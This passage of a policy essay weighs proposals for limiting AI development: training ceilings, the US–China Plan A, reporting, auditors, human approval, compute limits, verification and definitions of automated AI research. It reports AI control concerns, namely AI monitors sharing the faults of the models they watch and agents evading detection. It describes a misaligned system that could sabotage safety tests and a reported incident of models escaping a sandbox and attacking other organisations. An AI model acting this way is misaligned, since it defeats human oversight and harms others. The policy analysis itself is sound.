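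The paper therefore advises readers to lean towards Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable, or if they think that building more capable systems early would add little to safety or would be too dangerous. It recommends Plan A to readers who expect the deal to break down and think early scaling would be both useful and safe. Many people will hold a mixture of these beliefs. They could easily think, for example, that the deal is fragile and that expert-level AI is too dangerous to build, and the advice doesn't settle which concern should take priority.

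The risk that a deal will collapse is also a less clear reason for Plan A than the scenario suggests. A deal that failed in 2036 would leave both countries with AI systems as good as the best human experts. The scenario's default forecast, for a world without a deal, puts only about two months between systems of that level and superintelligence. A halt that failed in the same year would leave developers with much weaker models and more work to do before they reached the same danger. Plan A recognises this problem and includes reversibility among its four principles, so the two powers would agree to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapsed. The case for Plan A therefore depends on that arrangement working after the countries have stopped cooperating.

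Plan S also has a simpler rule. Governments would allow no new training until there was a strong consensus that it was safe, and violations would be comparatively easy to recognise. Under Plan A, governments would have to judge new models and algorithms for years while companies pressed them to approve each one. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* identifies poor decisions by governments and companies as its main concern. Public research should improve those decisions, but the plan acknowledges that it may also discourage companies from looking for embarrassing faults in their own models.

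Plan S postpones these judgements, but unless the halt is permanent, governments must eventually decide which systems are safe enough to build. They would have more time to prepare and, if the halt held, less pressure from a race. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks today's governments are not ready to decide.

### Whether anyone would agree to it

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he likens to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He still prefers Plan A to the alternatives because he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. Overall, he expects that nobody will solve the alignment problem in time.

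A 15% risk would be intolerable in almost any other technology. It can support Plan A only if the alternative is worse, and that comparison depends on Kokotajlo's very pessimistic view of the present course. Mowshowitz says that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should reject the plan. Someone who accepts that it is coming, but thinks a long halt could hold, would also have good reason to reject the plan.

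It is also uncertain whether China would agree. Some critics whom Mowshowitz discusses expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it behind the United States, and the United States to insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that there might then be no terms both could accept. But he notes that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the governments made them, and that the gains from a deal would grow as AI became more powerful.

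Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted each other, and Soviet spies had infiltrated the American atomic bomb project, but their officials planned the war together. He expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact, adjusting the rules as they learn more. This is a good description of the work Plan A would require, but the precedent is less encouraging about how long the cooperation would last, since the allies had a common enemy and fell out soon after defeating it.

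Richard Ngo, who advised the authors on drafts, criticised the scenario for making it hard to tell which events they recommend and which they included for realism. This ambiguity affects the 5–20% estimate, because "something like Plan A" could mean the whole sequence or only a verified slowdown with some shared research. A government might adopt the slowdown but leave out the openness, which leading AI companies and much of the US government would probably oppose. It would then have automated researchers without the public scrutiny that the authors consider the best protection against bad decisions.

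Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who rely heavily on American progress. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. This would limit how much automated research a company could do without capping the size of any model. But it would do little to slow the largest companies, since a fifth of their rapidly growing compute may soon exceed all the compute they use for research today.

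## The case for regulating automated research directly

Kokotajlo's rule on research compute would limit what companies do with their chips but not the size of their models. Several groups of researchers want governments to focus on rules like this. They think the danger comes from the work that companies hand over to AI systems and from how little anyone supervises it, and that a limit on training runs wouldn't change either.

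Under a training ceiling, companies could still use their existing models as researchers, in as many copies as their chips can run. Sarma and colleagues at RAND point out that models used this way have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of them, large or small, could subtly influence how later systems turn out.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, divides the work that companies are transferring to AI into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing code and preparing training data. Review means checking that work and monitoring the AI systems for harmful behaviour. Decision-making includes choosing research questions and approving major steps, such as deploying a model. Public evidence suggests that companies have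 handed over most of the execution and much of the review, while senior staff still make the most important decisions.

At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer. Checking a small share can be reasonable, and banks don't have staff read every card payment either. But AI companies use other AI models to do the filtering, and those may have the same faults as the models they monitor. Pistillo and colleagues think a misaligned system in this position could sabotage safety tests or corrupt the training of its successors, even if AI progress never sped up.

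A ceiling on single training runs also misses most of the computing that goes into research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending because companies use their chips more efficiently for some work than for other work. Still, much of the remaining spending probably goes to runs far smaller than the final ones, and a ceiling could leave many of these smaller runs legal. MIRI's draft addresses them by banning algorithm research. Anyone who finds that ban unacceptable needs another way to restrict research below the ceiling.

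### Reporting and embedded auditors

Governments know little about how far automation has gone, because it happens inside companies that mostly choose what to disclose. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call on governments to find out urgently. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark work at competing companies and are calling for closer oversight of their own research, though they and their co-authors mostly ask governments to consider measures, not to adopt them.

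Some of the proposed figures would help predict whether progress will accelerate, such as how a company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Others would show whether an acceleration had begun, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI systems. Companies would also report how they decide to use these systems more widely, who oversees them and what has gone wrong.

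The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a plan in August 2026 that asks for much of the same information but would encourage rather than require companies to publish their automation figures. Legal duties would cover risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. The weakness of voluntary publication is that the company furthest ahead would have the strongest reason to withhold its figures.

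Current laws leave large gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research. The bill would therefore base reporting on a model's ability to do research, regardless of its size.

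Better data on automation might not settle the argument about where it will lead. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, people who disagree about an intelligence explosion start from different assumptions about how AI research works. New data might therefore persuade neither side, and an explosion could be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks, the main existing data, may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. Reporting still seems worthwhile, since all the stronger measures depend on it. But a government that waits for data to prove that an explosion is coming might act too late.

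Auditors inside the companies could notice things that a written report leaves out. Chan, Winter and their co-authors cite as models the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. They also suggest that outside evaluators test AI systems before a company starts using them internally. The Institute for Progress proposes placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, inside the leading companies.

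On-site auditors can find out who approved a training run or whether someone switched off the monitoring. Under a treaty, each country could send auditors to the other's companies. But auditors who understand the research well enough to judge it also learn how to copy it. Valuable ideas in AI research can be short enough to explain in a conversation, so searching auditors' bags would do little to protect them. Companies will accept this risk more readily from their own government's auditors than from a rival's. Plan A avoids this problem by publishing almost all algorithms, but the Institute for Progress thinks some American breakthroughs may be too sensitive to publish.

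### Limits on research compute

Kokotajlo's example of 20% of compute for research and 80% for customers would be severe at first. The Institute for Progress says that leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve the public. A company that divided its compute equally would have to cut its research compute by 60%. That research compute would return to its original level once the company's total compute reached two and a half times its starting amount.

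A direct limit on automated research covers small experiments and running AI researchers, as well as large training runs. Officials also don't have to decide which capabilities are dangerous. But companies would try to classify research as something else. A company could sell compute to a friendly firm that did the research for it, or design its customer service mainly to collect training data.

A limit on automated research would also cover alignment research unless governments exempted it. Few people who worry about automated research want less alignment research, so an exemption seems likely. Officials would then have to judge what each project was for, and companies could describe much of their ordinary research as safety work.

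### Human approval

In a 2024 statement from Beijing, an international group of scientists proposed a red line for AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a rule that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who clicks "accept" on ten thousand lines of code has approved them in some sense, but may not have understood them. Pistillo and colleagues quote one developer's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

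A narrower rule might work better. It would require people to make the decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, deploying a new model inside the company or weakening the monitoring of AI systems. These decisions are rare enough for a named person to study each one and answer for it afterwards. Since people still make them, the rule would place little burden on companies at present.

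A rule requiring human approval would limit the speed of research more as companies automated more of the surrounding work. If human steps take up a tenth of the time a project needs, automating everything else can make the project at most ten times faster, however good the AI systems are. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that its AI sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. Companies would probably press hardest to relax the rule once it began to slow them down.

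Clymer and colleagues propose four safeguards, tied to two stages of automation, that are less restrictive than the red line. The proposals grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The group includes researchers from Western institutions and from Chinese ones, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The earlier stage begins when a company would lose more productivity in its software research by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, such as by starting an unauthorised training run. Both safeguards have to work against agents trying to evade them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

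The later stage begins when AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. They would need only a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, developers should rapidly tell their own governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research, and have security good enough to stop spies and AI systems from stealing their software. Clymer and colleagues say this stage may never come, because software improvements alone might not produce such rapid progress.

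The paper describes these stages as communication tools, not triggers, so a company that reached one would not have to stop anything. Outsiders also could not easily apply the layoff comparison, because it involves two things the company hasn't done. The safeguards are useful as a list of preparations. Most of them need more than two years of work, according to the paper, which appeared in April 2025. A company that began then might not be ready until after April 2027.

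### Triggers that redirect resources

The Institute for Progress wrote its plan in response to a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated research. The institute found the term vague and proposed a two-part definition. Governments would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute from those activities to safer work.

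The resources could go into serving customers and building new applications, or into research that makes further automation less dangerous, including alignment work and defences for society at large, such as better cybersecurity. The institute says AI might still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today. Its aim is to avoid sudden jumps in ability every week or day, which would leave nobody time to respond.

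The plan includes possible thresholds only as illustrations. One is a rate of improvement on tests that models have not yet mastered. Another is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A threshold for misalignment might depend on how much harm a series of incidents had caused. The institute doesn't think automation currently justifies acting on any such threshold. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines in advance, because a frightened government might otherwise impose a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

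Chan and colleagues list similar tools, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period and ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. They warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

A trigger imposes almost no burden if the danger never appears, and people who disagree about how fast automated research will go can still agree on what to do if it goes very fast. But most of the suggested thresholds detect a change only after it has happened. By the time a test shows that a model has improved too quickly, the company already has the model. The government must then confirm the result, decide on a response and get the company to move its chips, perhaps while the next model is in training. Few governments could do this if jumps came every week. MIRI sets its ceiling below existing models to avoid having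 to react in time.

The plan also leaves open what the incentives would be and how strong they would need to be to outweigh the profits from being first. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They mostly recommend preparations that would be useful anyway, such as more expert staff for the government.

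### International versions

A country that regulated its own companies this way might fall behind. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead over China at about eight months, so redirecting research for a year could use it up. The institute therefore wants to lengthen the lead with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. It would also act against distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. It thinks the lead might grow to more than two years in the best case, and American companies could then devote more compute to safety without falling behind.

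The institute also wants the United States and China to use their talks on AI risk to write joint guidelines for automated research. It expects a larger lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations, but China might not want to accept limits from a country that was using the time to pull further ahead.

The Beijing red line avoids this problem because it would bind everyone equally. But it is a statement by scientists, and no government has to follow it. To work as a treaty clause, it would need a definition of approval and some way to inspect for violations.

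Some writers would enforce a limit by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, as grounds for a rival state to sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage would not require a signed agreement to work as a deterrent. Chan and colleagues cite the strategy when they warn that the prospect of an intelligence explosion could lead rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. They suggest that governments make clear whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research.

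Deterrence still depends on knowing what the other side is doing. A state would have no reason to act if it failed to notice automated research, and it might attack a data centre serving ordinary customers if it wrongly suspected that research was being automated there. The more vaguely governments define the forbidden activity, the more likely such mistakes become.

### Whether a rival state could check

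A government can use the law to enforce rules within its own country. Courts can demand records, employees can report violations and managers can go to prison. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may be possible today without new technology. A foreign government has none of these powers over those companies and has to assume that their own government might help them cheat.

One method the institute discusses is putting simple power meters on data centres. Training a large model makes many chips draw power in coordinated peaks, while inference tends to use less power and to use it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that training and inference may be easy to tell apart if nobody tries to disguise the work, but it is an open question whether this would hold against a determined cheat. Even if it did, a power meter would not identify automated research, because research and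 customer service both run as inference.

To tell these activities apart, inspectors would have to examine the content of the work. They could rerun a small random sample of a data centre's computations and compare the results with what its owner declared. Or they could have a trusted AI system read the records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and erase what it had read. But the owner might prepare text that tricks the AI system, and neither method is ready for use. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI.

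Some rules would be easier to check than others. The institute suggests testing verification methods on mock agreements, including one that would ban running a particular model or small variations of it. Such a ban could take a known automated researcher out of use, but governments would have to identify the model first and add others to the ban as they appeared.

A harder example would allow reinforcement learning only when its purpose was to make models better aligned. The institute concedes that this "may be impossible to verify in principle". That is a serious problem for its own idea of pacing as an international agreement, because countries would be promising to move resources from risky research to safer work, and much alignment research also makes models more capable. A rival might be able to confirm that chips were serving customers, but it could not confirm that a research team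 was training a model for the permitted purpose.

Governments could make the task smaller by controlling where automated research takes place. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping some of these systems on isolated networks, and Plan A would confine AI researchers to special data centres. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few sites. They would still need some assurance that nobody was doing research in the ordinary data centres, which would again require examining the content of inference.

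Supporters of a training limit can grant that it is cruder than regulating automated research directly, since it forbids harmless large models and permits dangerous uses of existing ones. But inspectors can enforce it by checking chips and their connections, without understanding the research or reading anyone's conversations. The Institute for Progress largely accepts this comparison for now. It says a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres, and that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause.

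Direct regulation is more convincing as domestic law than as a treaty between rivals. A country could require reporting, auditors and human approval while it negotiated an international training limit, and the domestic rules would cover some of what the limit missed. But they would do little to reassure other countries, because if a government secretly used automated researchers, the auditors best placed to notice would be its own employees.

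## The case against a ceiling at this point

A training limit may be a bad idea even if it is easier to check than a rule on automated research. People who oppose setting a ceiling now have several independent reasons, and many of them would still regulate AI in other ways.

### Slow experiments and steady gains

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is like a separate species that might become superintelligent. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that there are many bottlenecks between a more capable model and its effects on the world, so he expects the changes to take decades.

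Narayanan is just as cautious about AI research itself. When Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude models do, he warned against reading them as signs of an intelligence explosion. A company can hand many tasks to AI without automating the whole research process, and it can automate the process without making faster progress. In software engineering, he says, many people expected output to rise sharply once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have reached that point, he says, but they release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

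AI research has slow steps too. A system that thought of a thousand improvements in an hour would still have to test them, which takes chips and time. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but without a sudden explosion. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, adding AI agents and chips to a problem also adds friction and repetition.

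Evidence published since Naam wrote in September 2026 is less favourable to his argument. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing for himself, sceptics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and they pointed to the company's fast-growing spending on compute. A doubled rate is still far from a runaway loop, but if the finding is right, it is hard to argue that automation makes little difference.

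The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) goes much further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and that by 2030 they will have produced AI that at least matches the best experts in every field.

Supporters of a ceiling don't need a forecast as bold as Patel's. Many of the bottlenecks that Narayanan describes slow the spread of AI through the economy, and an AI company using its own models to build the next one avoids most of them. MIRI's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either, since steady progress could also lead to superintelligence. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who opposes a halt, makes this point in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. He expects that AI, at its current rate of progress, will become superhuman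 in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

Narayanan also agrees with supporters about part of the danger. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they oversee enough points in the research process, but could lose control if AI systems improved themselves with no human involvement. He would regulate that kind of self-improvement, which he considers a more important and more tractable target than compute thresholds. He may be right about domestic law, but between rival states his approach has the same verification problem as other direct limits on automated research.

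### Whether current methods can lead that far

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, has a different objection. He has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because predicting text teaches a system too little about the physical world and doesn't make it good at planning. He thinks human-level intelligence will require a system that learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. If he is right, a ceiling would deny people better coding and research tools to prevent something that larger language models were unlikely to cause.

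Other writers doubt particular steps toward general intelligence. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably need new methods before it can learn efficiently from limited data. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automated AI research. He notes that the industry has narrowed its aim in recent years from general intelligence to coding and AI research.

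Recent results in mathematics count against LeCun's view but don't refute it. OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But computers can check proofs, so a model can practise on mathematical problems almost without limit. Naam calls such systems narrowly superintelligent and doubts that superhuman ability in mathematics brings superhuman judgement in other fields.

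Supporters of a ceiling can accept much of LeCun's diagnosis. AI research is largely coding and mathematics, and an automated researcher could use those skills to search for the missing method. According to Transformer, people who expect an explosion often imagine automated researchers inventing a far more efficient learning algorithm within months.

LeCun's view is still a problem for a fixed ceiling. If dangerous systems will work differently from today's, they may need much more compute or much less. A limit chosen with language models in mind might then ban many harmless models and still permit a dangerous one.

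### What a ceiling would cost

Someone who takes the danger seriously may still think a ceiling would sacrifice too much. The Hyperdimensional essay warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead governments to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine and to ignore the losses to economic growth and national security. Its author supports laws that keep people in charge of AI development. But he compares the wider campaign to the climate movement, which in his view began with concern about carbon emissions and came to treat energy use itself as a problem.

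It is very hard to estimate how much a ceiling would set back medicine, partly because more capable AI can't speed up every stage of medical research. The News India Times column *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* notes that curing cancer requires experiments on living systems, which take years to respond. AI might choose better experiments, but someone would still have to run them and wait for the results.

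Much of the benefit might also come from using existing models better. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, opposes a complete stop but argues that companies should give up the race towards self-improving AI. It proposes that they devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving users, and that the government direct its AI science programme, the Genesis Mission, at cancer. Developers have already committed $2.4 billion of compute to that programme. MIRI's ceiling would allow most of the column's plan, since existing models would stay in use and the technical body could grant exceptions for medicine.

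Opponents can't easily claim both that slow experiments make an intelligence explosion unlikely and that a ceiling would deprive the world of a cure for cancer this decade. If slow experiments hold AI back, the world loses less from a few years' delay. They also offer less protection against AI's dangers if AI is about to transform medicine anyway. Either way, the world would lose a great deal from a halt lasting decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that theirs might last that long.

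The loss to investors would come sooner. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, while a run at MIRI's ceiling would cost about $1 million. Data centres would keep some of their value, because their owners could still run existing models. But the Townhall column cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40% of their computing power for inference. They would have to find customers for the rest or switch it off.

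Inspection also has a downside, even if no government abuses it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Plan A would give the American and Chinese governments real-time monitoring of all computing, which the reader found at least as frightening as superintelligence. Few people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would agree, but the plan would certainly bring this monitoring in order to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen.

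Another reader thought the plan underestimated the temptation to cheat. The AI Futures Project gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario, and concludes that China would not find it worth trying. The reader replied that China would benefit even if the project failed, because the deal would have slowed American companies. The deal would slow China's own companies too, so this argument holds only if China's leaders care more about closing the gap than about making progress, which they might because China is behind.

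Supporters answer that the alternative to a treaty with some cheating is an open race, in which every country can use all its chips. A country that cheated would have to work with a small hidden supply and risk sanctions or an attack. But it would also gain more from success than it would in an open race, because every other country would have stopped.

### Arguing from uncertainty

MIRI generally responds that nobody knows enough to rely on these objections. It therefore wants a low limit, because governments can raise a ceiling that proves too strict but can't undo an extinction.

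Some people who start from the same uncertainty oppose drastic measures. In a critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments should work to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient, because drastic measures would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. The critic replies that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first without the technology being normal, but also opposes slowing down, for fear that adversaries would go on improving their offensive capabilities.

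The Institute for Progress wants near-term policies to bring some benefit even if automated research never becomes dangerous, to avoid putting cautious countries at a disadvantage, and to avoid creating powers that governments are likely to misuse. A ceiling below existing models would clearly fail the first test and might fail the other two.

A rough calculation shows that whether a ten-year halt would save lives on balance depends on how much it would lower the chance of extinction. About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. If the halt stopped AI from preventing 1% of those deaths, 6 million more people would die over the decade. If it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, before counting future generations. If it lowered the chance by one in a million, it would save 8,000.

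The argument for caution holds only if the risk is probable enough to take seriously and a halt would reduce it. Scher and colleagues accept the first requirement, since they grant that a one-in-a-million risk would not justify their treaty.

Without those conditions, the argument would justify banning too much. Nobody can prove that a training run of 10^23 FLOP is safe, or that an existing model won't turn out to be an excellent AI researcher once someone gives it better tools, so the same reasoning would justify banning both, and perhaps much of virology. It could also count against the treaty itself, which might start a war over a suspected data centre or leave the world without tools it needed in a pandemic. MIRI's comparison with a driver in fog assumes that braking is safe, but it may not be safe on a busy motorway.

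Supporters can answer part of this. They describe a specific way in which automated research could lead to disaster, and many AI researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, while virologists make no such estimate about virology. Millions of people have also used existing models without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that models of this size are safe enough, so the argument doesn't have to extend to banning them. For anyone who accepts these estimates, the argument is a reasonable case for a limit somewhere near present models, but it can't show that 10^24 FLOP is a better limit than 10^25.

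MIRI and the Institute for Progress disagree mostly about whether governments would be warned in time to act. Preparing now and deciding later makes sense only if the danger grows visibly over several years.

### What governments have agreed to

The US government has responded to recent incidents with voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS, 2026). None of its four layers of oversight caps the size of a training run or the amount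 of research that companies may hand over to AI.

IANS, an Indian news agency, describes Washington's strategy as managing risks without slowing technological development. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents. Both measures resemble the first steps on the gradual path that Scher and colleagues outline, but neither limits compute.

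When the accord was signed, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. By early December, the White House had set deadlines for the companies but had not made the accord binding. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December.

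Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord nonbinding.

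Smith doubts that governments could halt AI development completely, even if they were badly frightened. He thinks they could slow it down, but halving the present speed would only delay an intelligence explosion due in 2032 until 2037. He quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the advantages of automation are so compelling that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

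Vinge wrote before AI progress depended on chips that governments can count, so a ban on large training runs is more practical than he could have expected. His warning still applies to the part of MIRI's treaty that bans better algorithms, which is closer to what he had in mind.

Political positions can also change. The Townhall column cites a September poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence. Support might fall once people heard about the inspections and the economic losses. Still, the White House accord came less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, and a worse incident might persuade governments to accept binding limits.

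## Which degree of research automation a treaty line should name

Before governments could agree on a binding compute ceiling, they would have to decide how much research automation it should prevent, because that would largely determine how low it has to be. A ceiling meant to stop AI from writing most of a company's code would have to be below the compute used to train many models already in use, while one meant only to stop AI from designing its own successors without help could probably be much higher. MIRI's draft treaty leaves automated research out of its articles, but MIRI still needed some degree of it in mind when it chose 10^24 FLOP.

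AI companies and researchers have published many definitions of automated AI research, often to decide when a company should strengthen its safeguards. Some are based on how many tasks AI performs, some on which staff it could replace, and others on how fast AI is improving.

### What the definitions measure

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. Anthropic uses this scale for its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research has reached each level. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would find a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

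OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first goal in October 2025, in a statement quoted in elsiejang1's *Underdetermination at the frontier*. OpenAI later described the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It wants the automated researcher to advance work on deep learning and alignment, but that aim is too vague to serve as a test.

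Anthropic has changed what it measures. In March 2025, it set two thresholds for AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which counts better algorithms as well as more compute.

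Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. It listed no further change to this threshold in version 3.3, from May 2026.

The two readings give very different figures. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's benchmark scores were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Staff estimates are also weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it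 hard to judge how much AI helps them.

The table gives the main definitions. OpenAI's High and Critical levels come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The AI Futures Project uses its milestones to forecast AI progress.

| Source | Level | What counts as reaching it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, used in Anthropic's index | 3, collaborates | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Tasks |
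| | 4, leads | AI does most of a task from a general request; a person supervises and approves | Tasks |
| | 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Tasks |
| OpenAI's goals | Research intern | AI does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction | Tasks |
| | Automated researcher | AI advances deep learning and alignment research | Unclear |
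| Anthropic, 2025 | Lower threshold | AI fully automates entry-level research work | Staff |
| | Higher threshold | AI dramatically speeds up effective scaling | Speed |
| Anthropic, since version 3.1 | AI research threshold | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Speed |
| OpenAI's framework | High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Staff |
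| | Critical | AI outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Staff or speed |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Speed |
| | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Staff |
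| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | AI can replace a leading project's whole coding staff | Staff |
| | Superhuman AI researcher | AI can replace the project's researchers too | Staff |
| | Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | General ability |
| Clymer and colleagues | Earlier stage | Giving up AI would cost a company more than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Staff |
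| | Later stage | AI can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute or human help | Speed |

RAND's paper also includes a taxonomy of the ways AI systems contribute to their own improvement. Sarma and colleagues find that company reports leave out figures such as how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. This figure would be more informative than the share of tasks AI performs, because a company could automate a great deal of routine work without getting better ideas.

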